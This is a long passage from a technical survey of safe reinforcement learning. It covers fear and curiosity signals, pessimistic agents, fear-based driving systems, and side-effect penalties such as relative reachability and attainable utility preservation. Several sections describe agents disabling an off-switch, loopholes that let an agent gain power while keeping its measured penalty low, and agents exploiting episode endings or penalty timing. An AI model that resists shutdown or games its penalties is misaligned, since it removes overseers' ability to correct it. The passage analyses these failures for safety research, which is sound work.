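Curiosity methods reward the agent for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, whereas an uncertainty penalty discourages it from reaching them. A bonus makes sense where mistakes do little harm and lack of knowledge limits the agent, as in a simulator. There the robot should brake on the polished floor as often as possible, because each attempt improves its models. If a single mistake can do permanent damage and the familiar options are good enough, as in a real building with a staircase, a penalty makes more sense.

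A curious agent loses interest in the polished floor as it learns, but an agent that avoids the floor never gathers the data that would settle its models' disagreement about it. Its aversion therefore doesn't fade, which helps if the floor is dangerous but means the robot keeps taking a longer route if the floor is safe. Both kinds of agent can also respond to harmless novelty, such as a new poster on the wall, so it is better to measure disagreement about quantities that matter for safety, such as the distance to the edge.

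*"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines fear and curiosity in a single agent for ground vehicles. The method evaluates potential hazards and constrains the policy where necessary, while still encouraging the vehicle to explore unknown areas. It also scores how threatening and how unfamiliar each stored experience is to decide how often to replay it in training. The paper reports that, in simulation and real-world tests, the method learned from less data and reached better final performance, with higher success rates and more efficient driving.

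Lipton and colleagues found that replaying disasters more often did not help their DQN. Feariosity's success doesn't contradict that finding, because Feariosity also takes unfamiliarity into account and adds a separate constraint on the policy. But its success can't be attributed to the replay scheme unless the scheme also helps without the constraint.

Dong Hu and Chao Huang worked on both Feariosity and SAGE, but the two methods use curiosity in opposite ways. In SAGE, a large prediction error lowers the level of fear at which an expert takes over the controls, so the system is more cautious when its predictions are poor.

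### The case for pessimism, and its price

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, work out how cautious an agent must be to avoid disasters that its designers never thought to list. Their agent is an idealisation with unlimited computing power. It starts with a large collection of possible world models, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as it observes the world. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until they hold more than a share β of the total probability, and then picks the policy π with the best worst case:

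maximise over π: min V(π, ν), with the minimum over the models ν it has taken,

where V(π, ν) is the long-run value of policy π if model ν is correct. An earlier agent by Sunehag and Hutter had a maximum in place of the minimum, to encourage exploration.

Suppose the robot has three models, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The familiar corridor has a value of 0.70 in all of them. A new corridor has a value of 0.85 in the two likelier models, but in the third it leads to ruin and has a value of 0. At β = 0.95, the robot considers only the two likelier models, which have a combined probability of 0.97, and takes the new corridor. At β = 0.98, it must also consider the third. The worst-case value of the new corridor is then 0, so the robot stays with the familiar one. The new corridor's expected value is about 0.82, so the extra caution lowers the expected value of the robot's choice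 by about 0.12.

This caution provides a guarantee. Let E be any event that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/p,

where p is the prior probability of one particular model, which Cohen and Hutter call μ_E. This model matches the real world exactly until E happens, and from then on the reward is zero forever. (They write p as a product of two factors, but it comes to the same thing.)

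The proof uses the fact that μ_E and the true model make identical predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can favour one over the other. If β is close enough to 1, the agent very probably keeps μ_E among the models it plans for. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses an action whose worst-case value is positive. If no such action exists, it hands the choice to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy the designer already trusts.

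The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. The collection contains every world model within certain limits on computing time and memory, so it includes a μ_E for any event that a program within related limits could detect. The guarantee requires the collection to contain the true world, and it doesn't protect against an event that the mentor causes or one that has already happened.

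If p is one in a million, 99% confidence requires β = 0.99999999, so the agent must plan for the worst across almost everything it considers possible. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of practice under the mentor can raise the probability of the true model. The probability of μ_E rises only in proportion, so if μ_E starts out a thousandth as probable as the true model, it remains a thousandth as probable however long the practice lasts.

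The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent this cautious is as reluctant to take a shortcut for the first time as it is to cause a fall for the first time.

The mentor keeps such an agent useful by exploring for it. At each step the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, and estimates the reward it would get by letting the mentor act. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never asks for help. It can also outperform the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward ½, and the agent learns to favour the first.

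These performance results hold only in the limit and don't bound how much reward the agent loses along the way. Cohen and Hutter note that such a bound is impossible for environments in general, because an agent can fall into a trap it can never leave. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The agent is tractable only with very simple collections of models. An ensemble of networks is a rough practical analogue, but the theorem doesn't cover it, since there is no reason for any of its networks to resemble μ_E.

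### A driver and its adversary

A driving agent learns little about danger from ordinary traffic, because near-collisions are rare. In fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning (FNI-RL), He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, train a driver to respond defensively to danger. Rong and colleagues, who later ran the method themselves, describe it as a contest between two agents:

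- The driver maximises its return while keeping its total fear under a bound.
- The adversary maximises the same fear.

At each step the system combines the action distributions of both agents to choose the car's action. The adversary therefore helps control the car itself, rather than another car on the road. It pushes the car towards high-fear situations, and the driver has to learn to get out of them.

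According to NTU (2024), the Singapore university where the method was developed, the fear signal covers both anticipated harm and uncertainty. If so, the adversary also has an incentive to seek out unfamiliar situations, like a curious agent, while the driver has an incentive to avoid them. The weakness is that the same signal determines both which situations the adversary seeks and how the driver is scored in them. If the signal is low for a real danger, it gives neither of them a reason to treat that danger differently from a safe situation.

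He and colleagues report that FNI-RL achieved state-of-the-art results against other learning agents and performed comparably to 30 certified human drivers in safety-critical scenarios. NTU adds that it had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs in ambiguous situations, and beat the human drivers at avoiding a collision when a vehicle suddenly cut into its lane. The cut-in result is weaker evidence for the fear signal than it sounds, because a computer can react faster than a person even without one. The comparison with other learning agents is more informative, though it tests the whole method, including the adversary, and not just the fear signal.

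### Does fear need to know about the action?

Rong and colleagues object that the fear in FNI-RL depends only on the current state and not on what the action will cause. Similar states therefore produce similar fear, even when the traffic requires different responses. They illustrate the general problem with two driving scenes. A neighbouring car is about to turn in only one of them, but existing methods choose much the same action in both.

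The objection is weaker than it looks. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues also scores states, but the penalty still reaches the action that leads to a state, which is why going right on the hill lost 32 points and going left lost only 16. A state-based score does fail if the state leaves out something important, such as the other car's intention to turn, but adding that information would let it tell the two scenes apart. Rong and colleagues also cite FNI-RL for the ensemble of world models they use to predict the effects of actions, which is odd because a method with such an ensemble is at least equipped to look ahead.

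Brain-SAD adds the missing information by including each neighbouring car's relative distance, bearing, velocity and heading in the state. The ensemble predicts several steps ahead from a proposed action, and the algorithm computes fear from the predicted collision risk and the average margin of error, as in the formula above.

Two running totals determine what happens next. Rong and colleagues name them after norepinephrine, for nervousness, and serotonin, for calm:

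nervousness ← η₁ · nervousness + γ₁ · fear
calm ← η₂ · calm + γ₂ · (1 − fear).

Suppose both totals start at 0.5 and all four coefficients are also 0.5. A fear of 0.8 raises nervousness to 0.65 and lowers calm to 0.35, so an emergency policy takes control. If fear then drops to 0.3, nervousness falls to 0.475 and calm rises to 0.525, which returns control to the ordinary policy. (Brain-SAD learns the coefficients from experience.)

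The ordinary policy scores several candidate actions by subtracting a weighted fear penalty from the expected reward of each. The penalty combines the predicted fear with the output of a conventional cost critic, and its weight is a Lagrange multiplier. Training then makes the higher-scoring actions more likely.

The emergency policy proposes an action and replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies certain limits. One limit comes from the braking needed to avoid each car that is too close and getting closer:

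required acceleration = −v²/(2(d − d_min)),

where v is the closing speed, d is the distance and d_min is the smallest gap allowed. At 10 m/s, with 25 metres to go and a minimum gap of 5 metres, the result is −2.5 m/s². Rong and colleagues call this a "dynamic fear boundary", but it is the ordinary formula for stopping in a given distance and doesn't use the learned fear signal.

#### What the tests measured

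Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD at intersections in SUMO, a standard traffic simulator. They averaged the results over three training rounds of 150 episodes each. The table compares Brain-SAD with their own run of FNI-RL at two single intersections, one with moderate traffic and one with heavy. An episode counts as a success if it ends without a collision.

| | Brain-SAD | FNI-RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
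| Moderate traffic: success rate | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| Moderate traffic: collisions per 150 episodes | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Moderate traffic: median time to collision | 1.00 s | 0.85 s |
| Heavy traffic: success rate | 97.1% | 93.5% |
| Heavy traffic: collisions per 150 episodes | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Heavy traffic: median time to collision | 1.10 s | 1.14 s |

The gap in moderate traffic is little more than one collision in 150 episodes, which is within the variation between rounds. The difference in heavy traffic is more convincing, as Brain-SAD had fewer than half as many collisions. Brain-SAD also had the higher success rate in a stress test over six consecutive intersections. At the two single intersections, it led the best of the other 13 methods by only 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points.

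Brain-SAD was also the fastest method at both intersections, and it drove closer to other cars than many of the other methods did. In moderate traffic, its median time to collision was 1.00 seconds, compared with 1.71 seconds for the method with the longest. Rong and colleagues call its behaviour "somewhat aggressive". The fear-based system thus avoided more collisions but left less room for error, which is worrying if real traffic is less predictable than the SUMO simulation.

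#### Whether the fear signal explains the result

The comparison with FNI-RL doesn't isolate the effect of the fear signal. Brain-SAD differs from FNI-RL in having two policies, a learned switch between them and explicit braking limits, and any of these could account for fewer collisions.

Rong and colleagues also tested ten configurations of their own system, mostly with parts removed. At the moderate intersection, the ordinary policy alone succeeded in 97.3% of episodes, and removing its fear cost reduced this to 93.6%. The fear cost includes the output of the conventional cost critic, so this result shows that some safety cost helps but doesn't isolate the effect of an action-based fear signal. Also removing the limit on how far each update can change the policy raised the success rate to 94.9%, so differences of a point or so are probably noise.

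The largest effect came from the emergency policy. Used alone at the same intersection, it succeeded in 93.3% of episodes. The success rate fell to 92.0% without the braking requirement, and to 82.0% when Rong and colleagues also removed a fixed range for steering and acceleration. Most of the drop came from removing that fixed range, even though the system's main selling point is that its constraints adapt to the scene.

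None of the ten configurations replaces Brain-SAD's fear with a score based only on the state. Such a configuration would directly test the objection to FNI-RL, because it would change only the formula for fear and keep both policies, the switch and the braking limits.

### What the amygdala adds

FNI-RL, as He and colleagues describe it, models the function of the amygdala, a brain region that triggers defensive responses to threats. Rong and colleagues extend the analogy to other regions, including separate pathways for deliberate action and for emergency stopping. The analogy is useful for design because it suggests that a system should respond to harm before it occurs, and that a fast defensive response may need its own route to the controls. Both are reasonable engineering ideas that can be tested without reference to the brain.

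However, models of the same anatomy can use different algorithms. *Brain-SAD* computes the amygdala's output as a single fear score, while *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation* models the amygdala as a complete reinforcement learning agent. If the two neurotransmitters in Brain-SAD have the same coefficients, a single smoothed fear score would work equally well, because the difference between the neurotransmitters is just a running total of 2 · fear − 1.

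He and colleagues say their results shed light on "the crucial role of simulating the amygdala function". Better driving alone can't establish that role, because the same calculation would produce the same driving if its designers called it a risk estimate. A claim about the amygdala would need a comparison with an equally complex system that is not based on its anatomy.

Claims about the brain also need evidence beyond the labels given to parts of a model. In the published review of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making*, a reviewer describes the paper as arguing that the brain uses a Pavlovian fear system because the paper's models include components labelled Pavlovian.

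The usefulness of fear in animals does not show that an artificial version will be well adjusted. *Fear not* (2019), a review of research on fear memories, describes fear as highly adaptive but notes that maladaptive fear can lead to anxiety disorders and stressor-related disorders such as post-traumatic stress disorder.

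## Can an agent be penalised for damage that nobody has labelled?

A danger predictor trained on accidents or on people's judgements can predict only the kinds of harm that someone has already identified. An uncertainty penalty doesn't require anyone to identify harms in advance, but it doesn't discourage damage that the agent fully expects. For example, a delivery robot that can predict exactly how a vase will break receives no uncertainty penalty for breaking it. Impact penalties can cover such cases because they penalise any large or irreversible change the agent makes to the world.

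Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that intrinsic fear can keep an agent out of states with low reward, such as being trapped or broken, but won't stop it from damaging its surroundings if the reward doesn't account for that damage.

They use two examples to show what a penalty has to achieve. In one, an agent hurrying across a room can save a little time by walking into a vase. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both actions are irreversible, but only the first is avoidable. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they use a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

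r(total) = r(s, a) − β · d(s_new; s_base).

Here r(s, a) is the task reward, s_new is the state after the action, and s_base is a baseline state representing how things would otherwise be. The deviation d measures how much worse or different the new state is, and β sets the weight of this deviation. The two main impact penalties differ in their choice of d.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues first define how easily the agent can get from one state x to another state y:

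R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γ_r^N,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. If y is 10 steps away and γ_r is 0.99, the reachability is 0.90. If the agent can never get there, it is 0. With γ_r = 1 the distance stops mattering and, in a world without chance, R is simply 1 for "possible" and 0 for "impossible".

Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

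d(s_new; s_base) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s_base; y) − R(s_new; y), 0 ).

The sum is over every state y in the set S, and |S| is the number of states in S. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents states that have become easier to reach from offsetting states that have become harder to reach.

### A box in a corner

The formula's effect is easiest to see in a world with few enough states to count. The world below is a simplified variant of the Box environment that Krakovna and colleagues used. Numbers are floor squares and # is wall.

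```
1 2 # #
3 4 5 6
# 7 8 9
```

The agent starts on square 2, the box is on square 4, and the goal is square 9. The agent can push the box but not pull it. The box blocks the only way through, so the agent has to move it.

- On the short path, the agent steps down and pushes the box onto square 7. It then walks over 5 and 8 to the goal, which takes four moves in all. Square 7 has walls to its left and below, so the box can never leave it.
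- On the careful path, the agent goes round by squares 1 and 3 and pushes the box right, onto square 5. It then walks over 7 and 8 to the goal, for a total of six moves.

A state consists of the agent's position and the box's position. From the start, the agent can reach 48 states, because the box can end up on any of six squares (2 to 7) and the agent on any of the eight squares the box doesn't occupy. After the push on the short path, only the eight states with the box on square 7 remain reachable.

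After the careful push, the agent can still reach 37 states. It can no longer reach the eight states with the box on square 7. It also can't reach the three with the box on square 4 and the agent to the left of the box, because it can push the box back to 4 only from the right.

The table uses γ_r = 1, β = 10, and rewards of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each move. It compares each push with standing still, so the penalty applies once, and every other move is reversible and incurs no penalty.

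| | Short path | Careful path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 6 = 44 |
| States lost | 40 of 48 | 11 of 48 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Total | 46 − 8.3 = 37.7 | 44 − 2.3 = 41.7 |

The careful path wins for any β above about 3.3. Nobody had to tell the agent that boxes in corners are bad.

A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state, fails in this world. The agent can't return to it after either push, so both paths receive the maximum penalty and the agent takes the short one. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, this measure failed the Box environment with every baseline they tried, while relative reachability passed with all of them.

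### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task, and the agent learns a value function for each. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |,

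where ∅ means doing nothing and Q_i(s, a) is how much of auxiliary reward i the agent could collect if it took action a now and from then on pursued only that reward. The agent never actually pursues these rewards. They serve to measure what it could still do.

Since the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary, the algorithm divides by the total value of doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

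and the agent learns from

r(AUP) = r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s).

The scaling puts an upper limit on λ in the test worlds. When the agent reaches the goal, the episode ends, every auxiliary value drops to zero, and PENALTY equals SCALE. The reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

In the box world, a single auxiliary goal could give a reward of 1 at every step while the box is on square 5, with γ = 0.9. Once the box is there, the goal's value is 10. The agent needs three steps from the start to get it there, or four if it waits first, so the value of doing nothing is 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. Pushing the box into the corner reduces the value to 0, so the penalty before scaling is 6.56. Each of the first three moves on the careful path gets the box to square 5 one step sooner than waiting would, and the penalties for these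 moves are 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90, or 2.44 in total.

The formula penalises the careful path for making something easier because it counts gains as well as losses, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute change so that the agent would be penalised for avoiding shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch raises the agent's ability to do nearly everything, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalise this.

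### Compared with what?

Both measures need a baseline, and a bad choice creates incentives that the agent wouldn't have had without a penalty.

The obvious baseline is the starting state, which works as long as only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the agent only has to cross the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be reached again, and the penalty counts this as a loss no matter who caused it. Whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

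The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that version too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase rides towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent receives 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent incurs a penalty on every step that the vase is still whole. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the 50 points, and puts it back on the belt, where it goes on to break.

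Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, from the agent's current state. The agent receives a penalty once, when it rescues the vase. After that, doing nothing means leaving the vase safely on the floor, so putting it back would count as a new change.

The table gives the results for the discounted version of relative reachability.

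| Baseline | Lets the customer eat | Leaves the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

With γ_r = 1, relative reachability also passed all three tests with the plain inaction baseline. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty for it and had no reason to put the vase back.

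Looking at only one step misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. To catch such damage, the penalty can compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the state after the action and the other from the state without it. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later step, while Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted sum over all later steps. Both methods need a model of the world.

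Krakovna and colleagues also point out that doing nothing isn't always harmless. For a car on a winding road, letting go of the controls at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats makes no difference compared with a crash, so the driver can do it without a penalty. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone has to work that out separately for each task.

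Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty in each environment, picking the value that performed best on a hidden score that already included the side effect. This makes the penalties look better than they would if the damage were unlabelled, because the designer would then have no such score. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a λ so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent does its task, which doesn't require a hidden score.

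Turner and colleagues compared attainable utility preservation with relative reachability on five small gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, undoing a rescue, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests, and relative reachability failed the off-switch and rescue tests. Turner and colleagues trace both failures to the inaction baseline and the decision to count only losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass every test if both are changed to match their method. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether it is better to base the penalty on goals than on states.

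### From gridworlds to SafeLife

The exact form of relative reachability compares every state with every other. The box world has 2,304 such pairs, but a world with billions of states has too many to compare. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a much larger test environment, said that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

SafeLife is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread a long way. The agent moves through the grid and earns points for building or removing patterns of certain colours. Green patterns don't affect its points, and it can wreck them just by walking past. The side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differs from what it would have been without the agent.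 Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal, which they generated automatically:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps. A network learns to compress what it saw into one number.
2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, and a second network spends a million steps learning how much of it the agent could collect from each situation.
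3. The agent trains on the real task for another 3.9 million steps with the penalty included, while λ rises slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose a meaning for the number, and nothing in the procedure refers to green cells. The table compares the result with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns | 28% | higher than PPO |
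| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower than PPO |
| Build patterns, cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The method reduced side effects in all four tasks, though by very different amounts. In a separate comparison of settings on the first task, the method with its default settings caused just over half the side effects that PPO did, instead of 28%. Turner and colleagues note that the results depend on which randomly generated levels the agent gets.

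They also trained an agent with a crude penalty for any difference from the starting state. In the two middling tasks, one with more green cells and one with red cells to remove, this agent caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation but also earned less reward. Its fewer side effects are not very impressive, because almost nothing in those tasks changes unless the agent changes it, so the penalty nearly coincides with the side-effect score. In a third task, where cells appeared at random, the same agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. That task is the best evidence for attainable utility preservation, since it is the one where just preventing change doesn't work.

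Agents earned more reward with the penalty than without it. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acts as a shaping reward that speeds up learning, and the agents with it did learn faster once the penalty began. They didn't test this explanation directly. If they are right, some of the advantage over PPO might shrink with longer training.

Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight per run. When agents trained on more levels, side effects tended to rise, though the penalised agents still caused fewer than PPO. The penalty does nothing to prevent mistakes during training. A λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

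### Tests outside games

Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied some of these ideas outside games, mostly by reintroducing labels. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a method derived from attainable utility preservation on text games and real code-repair tasks. The method kept violations close to a chosen rate, but its penalty uses overseers' scores instead of the agent's own abilities.

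*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another while working on code. Some requests were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising that harm cut the share of trap favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The rate at which requesters completed their tasks fell by the same margin. The agents became safer partly by helping less, much as the SafeLife agent stopped moving when λ was too high. But the experimenters had specified the harm in advance, so the result doesn't show that a penalty can detect damage nobody thought of.

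Elsewhere the idea persists as a way to check actions. *Ajar* (2026) measures how well defences restrict an agent's use of software tools, and weights each forbidden action by how far its effects reach and whether anyone can undo them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that tools declare how reversible their actions are. Both cite relative reachability as a forerunner, but neither trains an agent with an impact penalty. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on language-model agents has mostly examined side effects at evaluation time.

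That leaves SafeLife as the strongest test here of a penalty that really does work without labels, and SafeLife is a game.

### Can an agent keep the penalty low and still gain power?

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but considered important problems unsolved. Perhaps the most serious is that an agent might keep its measured impact small while becoming much harder to control.

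Turner and colleagues found a loophole of this kind in the one-step comparison used by their own method, attainable utility preservation. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. Disabling the switch at the first step should incur a penalty of about 250, because the agent would otherwise be shut down. But the formula compares this with waiting one step and then acting optimally for the auxiliary goal, which means disabling the switch at the second step. The two options differ by one step of reward, so the penalty is 1.

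In general, an agent incurs almost no penalty for taking power that is already within its reach. The proposed remedy is to compare futures in which the agent goes on doing nothing for several steps, as with the vase on the belt. An agent that has only waited is switched off during those steps, while one that has disabled the switch is not, so disabling it is penalised. With nine-step comparisons and a perfect model of the world, the agent left the switch alone, but the version without a model did not. A plan that benefits the agent only after the simulated period would still escape the penalty.

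Krakovna and colleagues confirmed in tests with the inaction baseline that both measures led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only losses, and that neither did when they counted gains as well. They add that counting gains also hinders an agent from making improvements that people want. Designers still disagree about this trade-off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses a similar penalty with the stepwise baseline but aims to punish only harmful changes, which gives up the protection against gains in power.

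A harder case arises when an agent builds a second machine that pursues the main task, and the agent can't redirect it to anything else. Building the machine barely changes the agent's own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, so the penalty is small, however powerful the machine later becomes. Neither formula rules this out. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the problem by making an extended form of attainable utility preservation only one of five ranked objectives, giving obedience to the off-switch priority over the task, and separately requiring any machine the agent builds to accept shutdown too.

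*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a related objection, that these penalties protect the agent's options and not those of the people around it. Turner and colleagues have an answer, because they want the agent to remain able to achieve whatever objective its designers eventually choose. If that objective includes unharmed workers, injuring one reduces how fully the agent can achieve it. This answer works if the auxiliary goals depend on what happens to people. They did in the gridworlds, where each random goal assigned a value to every state, including those in which the agent had run into someone. Turner and colleagues concede that in a large world the agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

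### How much depends on the auxiliary goals?

In the box world, the choice of auxiliary goal can reverse the result. If the goal is "box on square 7", the corner, instead of "box on square 5", the short path moves the agent towards its goal and incurs a penalty of only 0.90 before scaling. The careful path makes that goal permanently unreachable, and its penalties add up to 8.10. An agent with only this auxiliary goal would therefore have an incentive to wedge the box.

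Turner and colleagues reply that the same behaviour keeps most goals achievable. This holds in the box world, where the short path makes five of the six possible goals of the form "box on square n" unachievable and the careful path only one, so a random draw will usually favour the careful path. In their gridworld with the crate, five random goals were enough to discourage the side effect. They argue that if the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, it would have taken an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't cause side effects".

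The SafeLife results complicate this reply. One goal worked well there, but four or eight worked worse, which is the opposite of the pattern in the gridworlds and which Turner and colleagues say surprised them. The type of goal also mattered. When they replaced the compressed image with a random weighting of its pixels, the penalty cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly in the other three. One plausible reason is that some goals are harder to learn, and a badly learned goal produces a penalty that is mostly noise. They found signs of this for goals built from more than one number.

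Relative reachability has a similar problem because it treats every state as equally worth keeping. In eight of the 11 states that the careful path loses, the box is stuck on square 7, so the agent is penalised mainly for losing the chance to get the box stuck. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them and learning the weights from human feedback. Similarly, Turner and colleagues expect that when the agent can see only part of its world, a few goals related to its work, such as handling vases or using the factory's equipment, would work better than random ones. Either change would probably help, but someone would again have to tell the agent what matters.

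## What goes wrong when agents are trained with penalties?

An agent may respond even to a sensible penalty in ways the designer didn't intend. It may end the episode to avoid further penalties, or become too cautious to learn its task. The danger predictor can also fail, either because accidents have become too rare to train it on or because the agent has found dangerous situations that the predictor scores as safe.

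### Ending the episode to escape the penalty

Suppose a robot needs 100 steps to reach a goal worth 1, and a poorly calibrated danger predictor subtracts 0.2 from its reward at every step. Ignoring discounting, walking to the goal earns 1 − 100 × 0.2 = −19. If the robot throws itself down the stairs on the first step, and the fall ends the episode with no further penalty, it earns −0.2, so falling is the better policy. Walking is better only if the goal is worth more than 19.8 or the penalty is below about 0.01 per step. The single-image fear signal in the Sidewalk experiment created the same incentive.

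Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and its relatives. In these agents' models of the world, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin et al. interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. For an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever, and this zero follows from the formula for value.

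If every reward is negative, zero is the best outcome available. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with only negative rewards, which knows how its environment works, will take an action that leads to certain death whenever there is one. With rewards of zero or more, the same agent avoids such actions as long as something better is available. In a task that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing, since every policy loses the same amount. Once the agent can die, a long life loses more than a short one, so the same subtraction can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. (They tentatively suggest using this to make an agent shut itself down if it becomes too capable, but concede that a suicidal agent is a safety risk in itself.)

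The same bias appears in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that several such methods implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found in experiments that when the learned rewards were always positive, agents prolonged every episode to the time limit and never learned the task. Always-negative rewards worked well in tasks where an episode could end only in success. In the GoToDoor task, where episodes could also end in other ways, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than a reward that could be positive or negative.

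*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a penalty for ending early or a bonus for every step the agent stays alive. In the robot example, the penalty for a fall would have to exceed 18.8. A bonus of 0.2 per step would cancel the danger penalty exactly, but a bonus of 0.3 would give the robot a net reward of 0.1 for each step of delay. Thomas and colleagues' method avoids this by continuing the penalty after a disaster. With γ = 0.99, falling and then receiving a penalty of 0.2 per step forever gives a return of −20, while walking to the goal gives about −12.3, so the robot walks.

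An agent can still exploit the timing of penalties when it has no way to end the episode early. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received its task reward at the end of the episode and penalties throughout, with larger penalties when it walked. Discounting gives later penalties less weight. At γ = 0.99, for example, a penalty of 10 postponed by 100 steps counts as only 3.7. The robot learned to stand and wait, then run to the target at the last moment.

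### Too cautious to learn

A large penalty for dying removes the incentive to die, but it can also stop the agent from exploring. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in Island Navigation, a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Water ends the episode with a negative reward, and the only positive reward is at the goal. The experiments used four maps with different starts, goals and shorelines, so that the agent couldn't memorise a single route.

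A standard DQN fell into the water early in training and then gave low values to nearly everything, including cells far from the shore. It ended up stepping back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit, which was safe but didn't reliably get it to the goal. A second DQN, which also received the distance to the nearest water as an input, learned low values for cells beside the water and higher values further inland. It continued to explore and found the best route. Both agents faced the same penalty, so the difference came from what they could observe.

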